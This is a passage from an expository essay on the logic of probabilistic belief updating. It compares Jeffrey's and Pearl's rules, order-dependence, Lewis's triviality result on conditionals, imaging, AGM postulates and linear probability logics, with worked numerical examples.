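The right side is an average, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. We take logarithms and then average over the outcomes with the weights ρ(y). The updates ω|p_y average to ω_J, so

D(ρ, π) − D(ρ, π_J) ≥ D(ω_J, ω) ≥ 0

The divergence from the evidence therefore falls by at least as much as the posterior diverges from the prior. With the three tests, it falls from 0.118 to 0.107, while the posterior diverges from the prior by 0.005. Jacobs and Stein report that it falls from 0.98 to 0.24 with the better test, whose specificity is 95%.

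The free energy update does not obey this law. Jacobs tried it on the 100 combinations of one to ten positive and one to ten negative tests, and the divergence did not fall in 37 of them. He finds this puzzling, because predictive coding is supposed to work by reducing such errors.

### Each rule and its own likelihood

If all three tests are on one person, Pearl's rule has a corresponding guarantee that updating won't lower the likelihood of the observed results. This likelihood is three times the validity of the conjunction on which the rule updates, and by the increase law, updating can't lower that validity.

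For tests on separate people, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus the number of tests times D(ρ, π). Since Jeffrey's rule never increases the divergence, it never lowers this likelihood. Jacobs calculates both likelihoods before and after each update:

| Distribution used | Probability of disease | Likelihood, separate people | Likelihood, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 0.3116 | 0.2858 |
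| Posterior from Jeffrey's rule | 7.3% | 0.322 | 0.2847 |
| Posterior from Pearl's rule | 4.3% | 0.3081 | 0.2861 |

Each rule raises its own likelihood and lowers the other rule's. When the results come from separate people, a higher probability of disease brings the predicted share of positives closer to two thirds. When they all come from one person, a higher probability of disease makes them less likely, because they fit a healthy person slightly better than a sick one.

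Jacobs chose the numbers to produce this conflict, which mixing the rules doesn't always cause. With the better test, both rules raise both likelihoods, because two positives and a negative then favour disease on either reading. But the guarantee holds only when a rule is paired with its own likelihood. The three medical statisticians who switched to Pearl's rule halfway lowered their likelihood from 0.3116 to 0.3081, though Jacobs notes that this did not seem to worry them.

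### An example in which the order matters

Suppose an agent wonders whether it rained overnight (A) and whether the street is wet (B). The agent gives probability 0.4 to "rain and wet", 0.1 to "rain and dry", 0.1 to "no rain and wet" and 0.4 to "no rain and dry", so A and B each have probability 0.5. One glimpse through a window sets the probability of rain to 0.8, and another sets the probability of a wet street to 0.3. We apply Jeffrey's rule to these two changes in turn.

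| | Prior | Rain to 0.8, then wet to 0.3 | Wet to 0.3, then rain to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wet | 0.4 | 0.282 | 0.505 |
| Rain and dry | 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.295 |
| No rain and wet | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| No rain and dry | 0.4 | 0.350 | 0.181 |
| Rain, total | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Wet, total | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The last update keeps the probability it assigns, but it can change one assigned earlier. Setting the probability of rain to 0.8 also raises that of a wet street to 0.68, because the two usually go together. Lowering the probability of a wet street to 0.3 then lowers that of rain to 0.63. In the other order, the last step sets the probability of rain to 0.8 but raises that of a wet street above 0.3.

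The two numbers are compatible, since some distributions give rain a probability of 0.8 and wet a probability of 0.3. An agent who wants both to hold at the end has to impose them together rather than one after the other.

The order of updates can also matter with medical tests, though the difference can be small. Jacobs takes the three tests and adds a second batch with one positive and two negative results. Jeffrey's rule gives a 5.9% probability of disease if the second batch comes last and 6.1% if it comes first.

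### Whether this is a defect

Bas van Fraassen and other critics of Jeffrey's rule argue that the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs, whatever order it arrives in. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that reversing the order of the probabilities fed into the rule is not the same as reversing the order of the experiences.

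Weisberg illustrates the reply with an agent who initially gives probability 1/2 to a raven being black. After a first glance the probability is 1/10, and after a second it is 9/10. The raven must have looked fairly clearly non-black at first and then very clearly black. If we reverse the numbers, it must have looked fairly clearly black and then very clearly non-black. These are different experiences, so it is not a problem if they lead the agent to different beliefs.

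Each glance changes the odds by a different factor depending on whether it comes first or second. In the first order, the glances multiply the odds of "black" by 1/9 and then by 81, and in the second by 9 and then by 1/81. In the rain example, setting rain to 0.8 multiplies its odds by 4 if this glimpse comes first, but by about 6.5 if it comes second, because the probability of rain has by then dropped to 0.38. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026) similarly explain in *Quantum Belief Characterization* that soft evidence has a meaning only relative to what the agent currently believes.

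I find this reply convincing against the charge that Jeffrey's rule treats identical evidence inconsistently, but it leaves a practical gap.

If the number depends on the agent's earlier beliefs as well as on the experience, we need another way to describe what the experience itself contributes.

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed a version of Jeffrey's rule in which the order of updates makes no difference. He described an experience by its strength, which we can measure by the factor it applies to the odds, and calculated the new probability from that. Suppose one glimpse always multiplies the odds of rain by 4, which takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, and the other always multiplies the odds of a wet street by 3/7, which takes 0.5 to 0.3. The probability of rain then ends at about 0.71 and that of a wet street at about 0.48, in either order. Field's version is in effect Pearl's rule, since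 a factor of 4 corresponds to a predicate with the value 1 for rain and 1/4 for no rain. The order therefore makes no difference, by the composition law.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same experience would then push a probability ever closer to 1. With a factor of 4, one glimpse raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, a second raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.98, although looking again through the same window in the same light provides hardly any new information. Under Jeffrey's original rule, a second glimpse that again sets the probability to 0.8 changes nothing. In terms of predicates, the problem arises because p & p differs from p when p is soft. A defender of Field could answer that the second glimpse repeats the errors of the first and so deserves a factor close to 1, but the factor would then depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on the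 experience itself.

Carl Wagner showed in 2002 that, under weak assumptions, two Jeffrey updates commute only if each has the same factors whether it comes first or second. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* concludes that anyone who assigns each experience a fixed partition, and thinks the order of experiences should not matter, has to accept factors that do not depend on the order. Wagner regarded his result as a defence of Jeffrey's rule, because updates commute once we identify experiences by their factors.

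### Rigidity and background beliefs

According to holism, how strongly an experience supports a belief always depends on background beliefs. A cloth's red appearance is good evidence that it is red if the light is white, but not if the lamp is red. David Christensen argued in 1992 that Jeffrey's rule is in tension with holism, and that Field's version contradicts it outright, because its factor for each experience is fixed and can't vary with beliefs about the lighting. In 2009 Weisberg combined this with Wagner's result to argue that Jeffrey's rule can't be both independent of the order of experiences and compatible with holism, because order independence requires Field's factors.

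Rigidity causes a problem here even without Field's factors. Suppose an agent starts by treating the colours of the cloth and the lamp as independent. A glimpse then sets the probability that the cloth is red to 0.8, with "red" and "not red" as the cells. Rigidity leaves the probability of a red lamp given each cell unchanged, so the two colours remain independent. If the agent now learns that the lamp is red, the probability of a red cloth stays at 0.8, when it should fall.

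We can avoid this by including the lamp in the possibilities. Let the glimpse be a predicate with the value 0.8 for a red cloth and 0.2 for any other cloth in white light, but 0.8 for every cloth under a red lamp. If the prior probability is 1/2 for a red cloth and 1/10 for a red lamp, the glimpse raises the probability that the cloth is red to 40/53, about 75%. Learning that the lamp is red then lowers it to 1/2. If we learn about the lamp first, the probability stays at 1/2 throughout. The final probability is therefore the same in either order, and it takes the lamp into account.

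This is ordinary Bayesian updating with a soft predicate on a larger set. It avoids the dilemma because the factor for "red" now varies with the agent's opinion about the lamp. But it requires someone to specify how probable the glimpse is under every relevant background condition. Jeffrey wanted a rule for agents who can't do this, and the dilemma remains for them.

Other critics doubt that all evidence takes the form of new probabilities for a partition. In van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier has landed in one of four equally probable quadrants. Her base tells her by radio that if she is in the north, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the east. This message changes a conditional probability, which Jeffrey's rule does not cover. One proposal is to choose the distribution that fits the message and has the smallest divergence between it and the prior. This agrees with Jeffrey's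 rule wherever both apply. In this problem, the probability of "north" stays at 1/2 if the prior comes first in the divergence, as Weisberg writes it, but falls to about 47% if the new distribution comes first. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern suggested in 1997 that the soldier should instead condition on the fact that the base sent this message, which requires no new rule.

### A rival rule based on accuracy

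Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, drop rigidity and choose the new distribution by its expected accuracy. Among the distributions with the required cell probabilities, the agent picks the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the prior. Inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, which is represented by 1 for the actual possibility and 0 for every other.

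The resulting rule adds the same amount to the probability of every possibility in a cell, or subtracts the same amount from each, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies them all by the same factor. If subtracting would make a probability negative, the rule sets it to zero and spreads the rest of the change over the others.

In Leitgeb and Pettigrew's example, someone in the distance is Paul with probability 1/3, Jeff with probability 1/2 or Taj with probability 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A glimpse lowers the probability of a man from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule keeps the ratio of Paul to Jeff at 2 to 3, and gives them 1/5 and 3/10. The rival rule subtracts 1/6 from each, and gives them 1/6 and 1/3. The expected inaccuracy is 39/50, or 0.780, for Jeffrey's rule and 7/9, about 0.778, for the rival. Leitgeb and Pettigrew print 35/54 for the rival, an arithmetical slip that makes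 its advantage look much larger than it is.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule, like Jeffrey's, is sensitive to order. Suppose another glimpse sets the probability of black hair, which Jeff and Taj have, to 3/4. Paul's final probability is 1/4 if this glimpse comes after the other one and 5/48 if it comes before. Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend this sensitivity with Lange's argument.

The rule can raise a probability from zero, which they consider an advantage. But it does not reduce to conditioning when a cell gets probability 1. In the water-pipe example, setting "not middle" to 1 gives the left pipe 2/3 and the right pipe 1/3, while conditioning gives 3/4 and 1/4. They explain that conditioning applies when the evidence removes possibilities from consideration, whereas here the agent still counts possible errors in the middle case.

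Adding equal amounts has odd effects on remote possibilities. Suppose there is a 9.9% probability that the postman is at the door and a 0.1% probability that a long-lost twin is, and a noise raises the probability that someone is there from 10% to 50%. The rule adds 20 percentage points to each possibility, so the twin rises to 20.1%, although the noise had nothing to do with the twin in particular. Benjamin Levinstein replied in 2012 that the rule is irrational, and concluded that we should reject squared distance as a measure of inaccuracy. A logarithmic measure, which defines inaccuracy as −ln of the probability given to the truth, leads back to Jeffrey's rule.

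The rule also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we split the case of Paul into two equally probable cases by an irrelevant detail, such as the result of a coin toss, his total probability becomes 1/9 instead of 1/6. Under Jeffrey's rule it is 1/5 either way. This seems a serious problem for a logic, where adding an irrelevant variable should not change what one can derive about the others.

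For Leitgeb and Pettigrew, if an agent has reason to keep the conditional probabilities fixed, rigidity becomes a further constraint, and only Jeffrey's rule satisfies it. They regard such constraints as coming from outside logic, and they do not claim that their own rule is logically valid and Jeffrey's invalid.

### What each position means for a calculus

On Field's view, a calculus needs only the Bayesian update as a basic operation, and composition lets us swap any two updates. Jeffrey's rule can still appear as an abbreviation, because it translates into Pearl's rule as an update with the predicate given by the sum over all outcomes y of (ρ(y) / π(y)) · p_y, rescaled if necessary. This predicate depends on the current probabilities π, so we can't use composition to swap two Jeffrey updates while keeping their target probabilities ρ.

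On Lange's view, Jeffrey's rule should have its own operator, which takes the target probabilities as input and obeys no general law of exchange. It still obeys a restricted law, by which two Jeffrey updates commute if neither changes the predicted probabilities of the outcomes that the other concerns, because each then multiplies the distribution by the same predicate in either order. This condition fails in the rain example, where setting the probability of rain to 0.8 raises that of "wet" from 0.5 to 0.68. It would hold if rain and wet were independent.

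Holists would want neither fixed factors nor fixed conditional probabilities as axioms. They need a language that can add background variables to a state and let the evidence depend on them. If Leitgeb and Pettigrew are right about rigidity, it belongs among the premises of a derivation, because Jeffrey's posterior follows from the new cell probabilities and rigidity together, but not from the new cell probabilities alone.

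## Whether an update can be expressed by a conditional sentence

The simplest logic of updating would have no symbol for the update. It would add a connective → to ordinary logic, so that any two propositions A and B form a sentence A → B, "if A then B". The probability of this sentence before the update would equal the probability of B after it:

(ω ⊨ A → B) = (ω|A ⊨ B), if A has non-zero probability in ω

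Every statement about a posterior would then be a statement about the prior, and the rules for updating would be rules for "if".

The idea comes from the study of ordinary language. In 1965 Ernest Adams argued that people are willing to assert "if A then B" to the extent that B is probable given A. Robert Stalnaker proposed the stronger claim in the equation, that a conditional is true or false like any other sentence and that its probability of being true is the probability of B given A. David Lewis refuted this claim in 1976. Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Lewis had earlier suggested it himself, in a textbook he abandoned in 1969.

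The "if" of classical logic does not satisfy the equation. It makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false or B is true. For a fair die, "if the number is even, it is a six" is then true if the roll is 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3. But the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, showed that no connective forms a conditional whose probability always equals the corresponding conditional probability. Let ω be the distribution for a fair die, A the proposition that the number is even, and C the proposition that it is a six.

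1. By the averaging law, (ω ⊨ A → C) = (ω ⊨ C) · (ω|C ⊨ A → C) + (ω ⊨ ¬C) · (ω|¬C ⊨ A → C). For the die, the weights are 1/6 and 5/6.
2. The equation also applies to the distribution ω|C, so (ω|C ⊨ A → C) = ((ω|C)|A ⊨ C) = 1. Someone who has learned that the number is a six remains certain of it after learning that it is even.
3. In the same way, (ω|¬C ⊨ A → C) = ((ω|¬C)|A ⊨ C) = 0. Someone who has ruled out a six does not bring it back on learning that the number is even.
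4. Putting these values into the first line gives (ω ⊨ A → C) = (ω ⊨ C) · 1 + (ω ⊨ ¬C) · 0 = (ω ⊨ C), which is 1/6.
5. But the equation applied to ω itself gives (ω ⊨ A → C) = (ω|A ⊨ C), which is 1/3.

So 1/6 would have to equal 1/3. In general, learning A could never change the probability of C if "A and C" and "A and not C" both have non-zero probability. Lewis called this a triviality result because the equation can hold for all distributions only in a language that cannot describe three mutually exclusive possibilities.

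Step 1 assumes that the conditional is a predicate whose validity obeys the averaging law. This law also holds for soft predicates, so letting the conditional be partly true at some possibilities doesn't block the proof. The proof also assumes that A → C is the same predicate before and after an update. Steps 2 and 3 apply the equation to ω|C and ω|¬C, so they require it to hold after further conditioning. Most of the dispute has been about this last premise.

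### Restricting the evidence

One might object that nobody learns only that a die did not land on six. Evidence is usually more specific, so perhaps the equation need not hold after conditioning on such a proposition. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted the objection and repaired the proof so that it requires only that the agent can learn which cell of some finite partition is true. Suppose someone will be told whether the die landed high (4, 5 or 6) or low. By the equation, the probability of "if even, then high" is 2/3 before the news, 1 after "high" and 0 after "low". The average of the last two is 1/2, but it should equal the probability before the news.

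A more cautious agent might use Jeffrey's rule to avoid the permanent certainty that conditioning brings, and Lewis gave another proof for this case. Suppose a glimpse changes the probability of "high" from 1/2 to some other value c. The posterior is then a weighted average of two fixed distributions, so the validity of any fixed predicate is linear in c. But the probability of "high" given "even" becomes 2c/(1 + c), which is not linear. It is 2/3 at c = 1/2 and 6/7 at c = 3/4. A fixed predicate that matched it at both values would have a validity of 16/21, about 76.2%, at c = 5/8, while the conditional probability there is 10/13, about 76.9%.

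Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects that Lewis's argument relies on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on belief a rational requirement. This objection may save a weaker claim about how people should believe, but it does not help a calculus much, because a rule for states has to remain correct after an update if the result is to be a state that can itself be updated.

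Another option is to let the meaning of the conditional depend on the distribution. For the fair die, take a soft predicate with the value 1 at six, 0 at two and four, and 1/3 at the odd numbers. Its validity is 1/6 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/3, as the equation requires. Once the agent has ruled out a six, however, the value at the odd numbers has to drop to 0. Lewis conceded that his proofs do not apply to conditionals whose meaning varies in this way, and said that Stalnaker and van Fraassen had proposed them. A calculus would then have to mark each arrow with its distribution, so using the connective would no longer let us avoid naming the states.

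### Conditionals that cannot be nested

Adams avoided the problem by restricting the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, his 1975 theory covers only conditionals that do not contain other conditionals, and concerns when to accept them rather than when they are true. Lewis's first step splits "if A then C" into the cases C and not C. This requires sentences such as "C, and if A then C", which Adams's language does not contain.

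Dambreville, in *Deterministic modal Bayesian Logic*, reads "if A then B" as saying that B is nearly certain given A, and derives a rule about updating known as cautious monotonicity: from "if A then B" and "if A then C", infer "if A and B then C". Suppose B and C each have a probability of at least 99% after an update on A. Then "B and not C" has a probability of at most 1%. A further update on B divides this by the probability of B, so "not C" then has a probability of at most 1/99. However, one cannot infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C". For example, penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins don't.

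Because conditionals can't be nested, we can't write "if A, then if B then C" for the probability of C after two updates, but by the composition law "if A and B then C" has the same probability. A more serious limitation is that a conditional can't serve as evidence. For example, the language can't express an update on the radio message in the Judy Benjamin problem, which gives the odds of "east" if the soldier is in the north.

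### Conditionals in a larger algebra

Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2020), in *Boolean algebras of conditionals, probability and logic*, let conditionals combine freely with "and", "or" and "not", but place them in a larger algebra than the original propositions. They write (a | b) for "a given b" and require the following, where b and c are not contradictions:

- (b | b) is always true.
- "(a | b) and (c | b)" is the same as (a & c | b).
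- The negation of (a | b) is (¬a | b).
- (a & b | b) is the same as (a | b).
- If a implies b and b implies c, then "(a | b) and (b | c)" is the same as (a | c).

The last condition is a non-numerical version of the product rule. For the water pipes, "left given not middle" together with "not middle" is equivalent to "left", and the probabilities agree, since 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2.

The possibilities in the larger algebra are orders of the original ones. The first item in an order is what actually happens, the second is what happens if we exclude the first, and so on. To get the probability of an order, we draw the items one at a time without replacement, normalising after each draw. For a drop that leaves by the left, middle or right pipe with probability 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6, this gives:

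| Order | Probability | First pipe other than the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Left, middle, right | 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3 | Left |
| Left, right, middle | 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 | Left |
| Middle, left, right | 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/4 | Left |
| Middle, right, left | 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12 | Right |
| Right, left, middle | 1/6 · 3/5 = 1/10 | Right |
| Right, middle, left | 1/6 · 2/5 = 1/15 | Right |

The conditional "left given not middle" is true in an order if the first pipe other than the middle is the left one. The three orders where this holds have a total probability of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as the posterior from conditioning. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the probabilities match for every conditional if there are finitely many possibilities and each has non-zero probability. The algebra grows quickly, since three pipes have 6 orders and the six faces of a die have 720.

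This does not contradict Lewis's theorem, because the equation no longer holds after conditioning. Dambreville explains that with conditionals outside the original algebra, extending a distribution and then conditioning it need not give the same result as conditioning first and then extending. In the die example, step 3 of the proof fails. Ruling out all orders that begin with six leaves orders with a total probability of 5/6. In some of these, an odd number comes first and six is the first even number. They have a total probability of 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6, so "six given even" now has a probability of (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5, where step 3 required 0. The average in step 1 is then 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 1/5 = 1/3, and the contradiction disappears.

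However, for someone who knows that the number is not a six and then learns that it is even, the correct answer is 0, not 1/5. To get 0, we have to update the distribution over the six faces and then recompute the probabilities of the orders from the result. The algebra therefore describes updates of the initial distribution, but it does not describe the step that makes an updated distribution the new starting point.

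Flaminio and colleagues also give a sound and complete logic for these conditionals, which again excludes nesting. Dambreville's logic allows nesting, and any distribution over ordinary propositions extends to it. It still avoids Lewis's result, through the same mismatch between extending a distribution and conditioning it. Neither system includes soft predicates in its evidence.

### Imaging

In his 1976 paper Lewis also described an update that a connective can express. It is called imaging, and it needs a notion of nearness between possible worlds, which here are simply the possibilities to which ω gives probabilities. For every world w and every proposition A that is true somewhere, there is one nearest world in which A is true. If A is true in w, this is w itself. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world to its nearest A-world:

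(ω imaged on A)(v) = the sum of ω(w) over all worlds w whose nearest A-world is v

Suppose the left pipe is the nearest alternative to the middle one. Imaging on "not middle" then moves the middle pipe's entire 1/3 to the left pipe, which ends up with 5/6, while the right pipe stays at 1/6. Conditioning gives the left and right pipes 3/4 and 1/4 respectively. In the plumbing analogy, imaging is an overflow from the middle pipe into the left one.

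The matching connective makes A → B true in a world if B is true in the nearest A-world. "If not middle, then left" is true at the left pipe and at the middle pipe, whose nearest alternative is the left, but false at the right pipe. Its probability is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, the same as the probability of "left" after imaging. These probabilities are always equal, because both add up the probabilities of the worlds whose nearest A-world makes B true. The predicate has the values 1, 1, 0 whatever the prior, so its meaning does not change with the distribution.

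Lewis also proved a converse. Suppose an update matches some conditional for every distribution, and the conditional is always either true or false. If a distribution gives all its probability to one world w, then A → C has probability 1 or 0, because it is either true or false in w. The updated distribution must therefore give every C a probability of 1 or 0, so it must put all its probability on a single world. This world serves as the nearest A-world to w, and A → C is true in w exactly when C is true in that world.

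Unlike conditioning, imaging also needs no side condition on the prior, which is another advantage. If all the water flowed through the middle pipe before somebody blocked it, conditioning would give no result, but imaging would send all of it to the left. The disadvantage of imaging is that probability alone doesn't determine which worlds are near, so a calculus would have to include the nearness relation among its premises.

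### Several nearest worlds

A world w may have no single nearest world in which the learned proposition A is true. Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, study updates that may divide the probability of w among several other worlds. A selection function picks the set of nearest worlds in which A is true, and a second function fixes the share each receives. Imaging is the case with one nearest world. Conditioning also fits this scheme if the shares may depend on the prior.

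The matching conditional is true in w if B is true in all the selected worlds. Flaminio and colleagues prove that its probability equals that of B after the update, for all A and B, only if there is always exactly one selected world. Otherwise it is just a lower bound. In the table, the selection function picks both the left and the right pipe for the middle one in the last two rows:

| Where the middle pipe's 1/3 goes | Left after the update | Right after the update | Probability of "if not middle, left" |
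|---|---|---|---|
| All to the left (imaging) | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Half to each side | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| In the ratio 3 to 1 (conditioning) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last two rows, "if not middle, left" is true only at the left pipe and "if not middle, right" only at the right one. Their probabilities add up to 2/3, because neither is true at the middle pipe. The probability of such a conditional, as a function of its consequent, is a belief function in Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that generalises probability. A belief function's value for "left or right" can be greater than the sum of its values for "left" and "right".

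Flaminio and colleagues conclude that few candidates remain for an operator whose probability matches these updates. But their conditionals have to be true or false in each world, and soft predicates can express somewhat more. If half of the middle's probability always goes left, "if not middle, left" can be given the value 1 at the left pipe, 1/2 at the middle and 0 at the right. Its validity is 2/3, which is the updated probability of left. The shares form a channel from pipes to pipes. The update pushes the distribution forward through this channel, and the conditional is the consequent pulled back through it. The conditional's validity before the update therefore equals the consequent's validity after it, as with the click detector.

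This works for any fixed shares, but in conditioning the shares depend on the prior. The 3 to 1 split comes from the prior probabilities of the left and right pipes. A predicate that doesn't depend on the prior therefore can't reproduce conditioning for every prior, which is Lewis's result again.

### The AGM postulates

If no connective can express every update, one might look instead for principles that all updates obey. The best-known principles for changing beliefs are the AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. They apply to an agent whose beliefs form a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it.

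One way to apply them to probabilities is to say that the agent believes whatever is probable enough. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) examine when this works in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*. With a threshold of 60%, someone with the prior for the pipes believes "not middle" (2/3) and "not right" (5/6), but not "left" (1/2), even though it follows from the other two. With a threshold of 5/6, the problem disappears because the only belief apart from logical truths is "not right", and both of the pipes it allows are more probable than the one it excludes.

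Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, avoid thresholds by taking statements about probabilities as the beliefs, for example "the probability of left is at least 0.4" or "left is three times as probable as right". For such statements, the six basic postulates are:

1. The revised beliefs contain everything that follows from them.
2. They include the new information.
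3. They contain nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new information together.
4. If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, everything that follows from both is among the revised beliefs.
5. The revised beliefs are consistent unless the new information contradicts itself.
6. Logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same revised beliefs.

Zhuang and colleagues show that conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and imaging each agree with some revision that satisfies all six. They differ in which old statements the agent keeps. In the prior for the pipes, "left" is three times as probable as "right", and "left or middle" has a probability of 5/6. These statements can't both remain true once "middle" has probability 0. Conditioning keeps the first and gives "left" a probability of 3/4, while imaging keeps the second and gives it 5/6.

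Having all three updates in one framework is useful, especially since the framework also covers agents who know only some of the probabilities. But satisfying the postulates is a very weak test. A complete prior assigns "not middle" probability 2/3, and the new information assigns it probability 1. These contradict each other, so together they imply everything. The third postulate then excludes nothing, and the fourth doesn't apply. The remaining requirements are that the result be consistent, make "not middle" certain, and not depend on the wording of the new information.

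A rule that gave the left pipe a probability of 1/1000 after this news would also satisfy all six postulates, although the evidence does not count against that pipe. To derive 3/4, a calculus needs a further axiom, either the product rule or the requirement to keep the ratios.

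## Probability logics that describe posteriors without an update operator

Revision postulates barely constrain the posterior for the left pipe because they don't include the product rule. A language whose formulas contain numerical probabilities can express that rule, at least as a relation between prior probabilities. Several such languages have complete proof systems, but none has a symbol for the update, so each needs another way to describe the update's result.

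### Linear inequalities between probabilities

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988, with a longer version in 1990), introduced the standard language of this kind. Its basic formulas have the form

a₁ · P(A₁) + … + aₙ · P(Aₙ) ≥ b

where A₁, …, Aₙ are ordinary propositional formulas and the other letters stand for fixed numbers. We can combine these inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The system has four axioms for probability:

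- P(true) = 1
- P(A) ≥ 0
- P(A & B) + P(A & ¬B) = P(A)
- P(A) = P(B) if A and B are logically equivalent

It also includes propositional logic and every general law about linear inequalities, such as the one that lets us add two of them.

The language has no symbol for conditional probability, but it can still express that B has probability at least q given A. Multiplying out the fraction in P(A & B) / P(A) ≥ q gives P(A & B) − q · P(A) ≥ 0, which is linear because q is a fixed number. This formula is also true if A has probability 0, so stating that the posterior exists requires adding P(A) > 0.

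We can now derive the probability of 3/4 for the left pipe without a complete prior, knowing only that the drop leaves by exactly one pipe and that P(left) = 3 · P(right).

1. "Not middle" is equivalent to "left or right", so P(not middle) = P(left) + P(right).
2. Multiplying by 3 and using the premise gives 3 · P(not middle) = 4 · P(left).
3. "Left" is equivalent to "left and not middle", so 4 · P(left & not middle) = 3 · P(not middle).

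The last line means that "left" has probability 3/4 given "not middle". This holds however much water flows through the middle pipe, as long as some flows elsewhere.

Fagin and colleagues prove that the system is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For any particular argument, this is a linear inequality, so completeness guarantees that one can derive it in the system.

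Completeness does not extend to infinite sets of premises. No real value of P(A) satisfies both P(A) > 0 and P(A) ≤ 1/n for every positive whole number n, but any finite selection of these premises is satisfiable. A derivation uses only finitely many premises, so it can't reach a contradiction from the full set.

Deciding whether some distribution satisfies a given formula is NP-complete. Satisfiability in propositional logic is also NP-complete, so adding probabilities does not move the problem into a harder class.

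### Which posteriors need products

Evidence in this language consists of propositions, which are sharp, but linear inequalities can also describe an update with a soft predicate if its values are fixed numbers. With the three taps open by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, the statement that the left pipe's posterior is at least 3/5 becomes

8 · P(left) ≥ 6 · P(middle) + 9 · P(right)

A second Bayesian update changes only the coefficients of the probabilities, according to the composition law. However, we have to calculate these coefficients before writing the formula, which then doesn't show the separate updates.

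Other statements multiply probabilities by each other. "Learning A makes B more probable" becomes P(A & B) > P(A) · P(B), for example. Jeffrey's rule usually needs products too. Suppose a glimpse sets the probability of rain to 0.8. The statement that a wet street then has probability at least q becomes

0.8 · P(wet & rain) · P(no rain) + 0.2 · P(wet & no rain) · P(rain) ≥ q · P(rain) · P(no rain)

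If another glimpse then sets "wet" to 0.3, a statement about the resulting probability of rain involves products of four probabilities from the original prior. Every further update makes the formula longer, because the language has no name for the intermediate distributions.

Fagin and colleagues also studied a richer language with products and quantifiers over real numbers. Halpern and Pucella built their logic of evidence on this richer language. The linear version has been used in dynamic logics, whose reduction axioms translate statements about updates into statements about the prior.

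### A logic of evidence

Alice picks a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and Bob sees it land heads a hundred times. This seems very strong evidence for the double-headed coin, but Bob can't calculate the probability that the coin is double-headed without knowing how Alice chose. If she picks the double-headed coin with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the coin is still almost certainly fair. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2006) therefore treats evidence as a function from priors to posteriors, and describes this function without choosing a prior.

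Their starting point is what we have called a channel, with hypotheses as the hidden states. If c(h)(y) is the probability of observation y under hypothesis h, the weight that y lends to h is

w(y, h) = c(h)(y) / the sum of c(g)(y) over all hypotheses g

For the hundred heads, the weight of the double-headed coin is 2¹⁰⁰/(1 + 2¹⁰⁰), which is almost 1. For the medical test with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, a positive result gives "ill" a weight of 9/13 and "healthy" a weight of 4/13. These weights add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities of the hypotheses, which we get by multiplying each weight by the prior probability and normalising. With a prevalence of 5%, the probability of "ill" is then 9/85, as we found earlier.

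Halpern and Pucella describe the combination as a case of Dempster's rule for combining evidence in Dempster–Shafer theory. The combination is also a Bayesian update, because the weights are the pulled-back predicate divided by a constant, which we can ignore by the scaling law.

The logic has separate symbols for the prior and the posterior, which we can write as P₀ and P₁. The inequality P₁(h) > P₀(h), which one cannot write with a single P, is therefore an ordinary formula. An axiom connects the two probabilities when y is the observation actually made:

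P₀(h) · w(y, h) = P₁(h) · (the sum of P₀(g) · w(y, g) over all hypotheses g)

Suppose there are two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and y gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. We know only that the prior probability of h₁ is at least 1/100.

1. The axiom gives P₀(h₁) · 2/3 = P₁(h₁) · (P₀(h₁) · 2/3 + P₀(h₂) · 1/3).
2. The two priors add up to 1. If we write x for P₀(h₁) and multiply by 3, we get 2x = P₁(h₁) · (1 + x).
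3. Since 2x/(1 + x) increases with x, and x is at least 1/100, P₁(h₁) is at least 2/101.

The logic can thus derive a bound on the posterior from a bound on the prior. Halpern and Pucella suggest adding an operator for knowledge, so that someone who knows only a range for the prior can also know a range for the posterior. If the evidence gives one of two hypotheses a weight of 3/4, a prior between 10% and 20% for that hypothesis leads to a posterior between 25% and about 43%.

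### The cost of the weights

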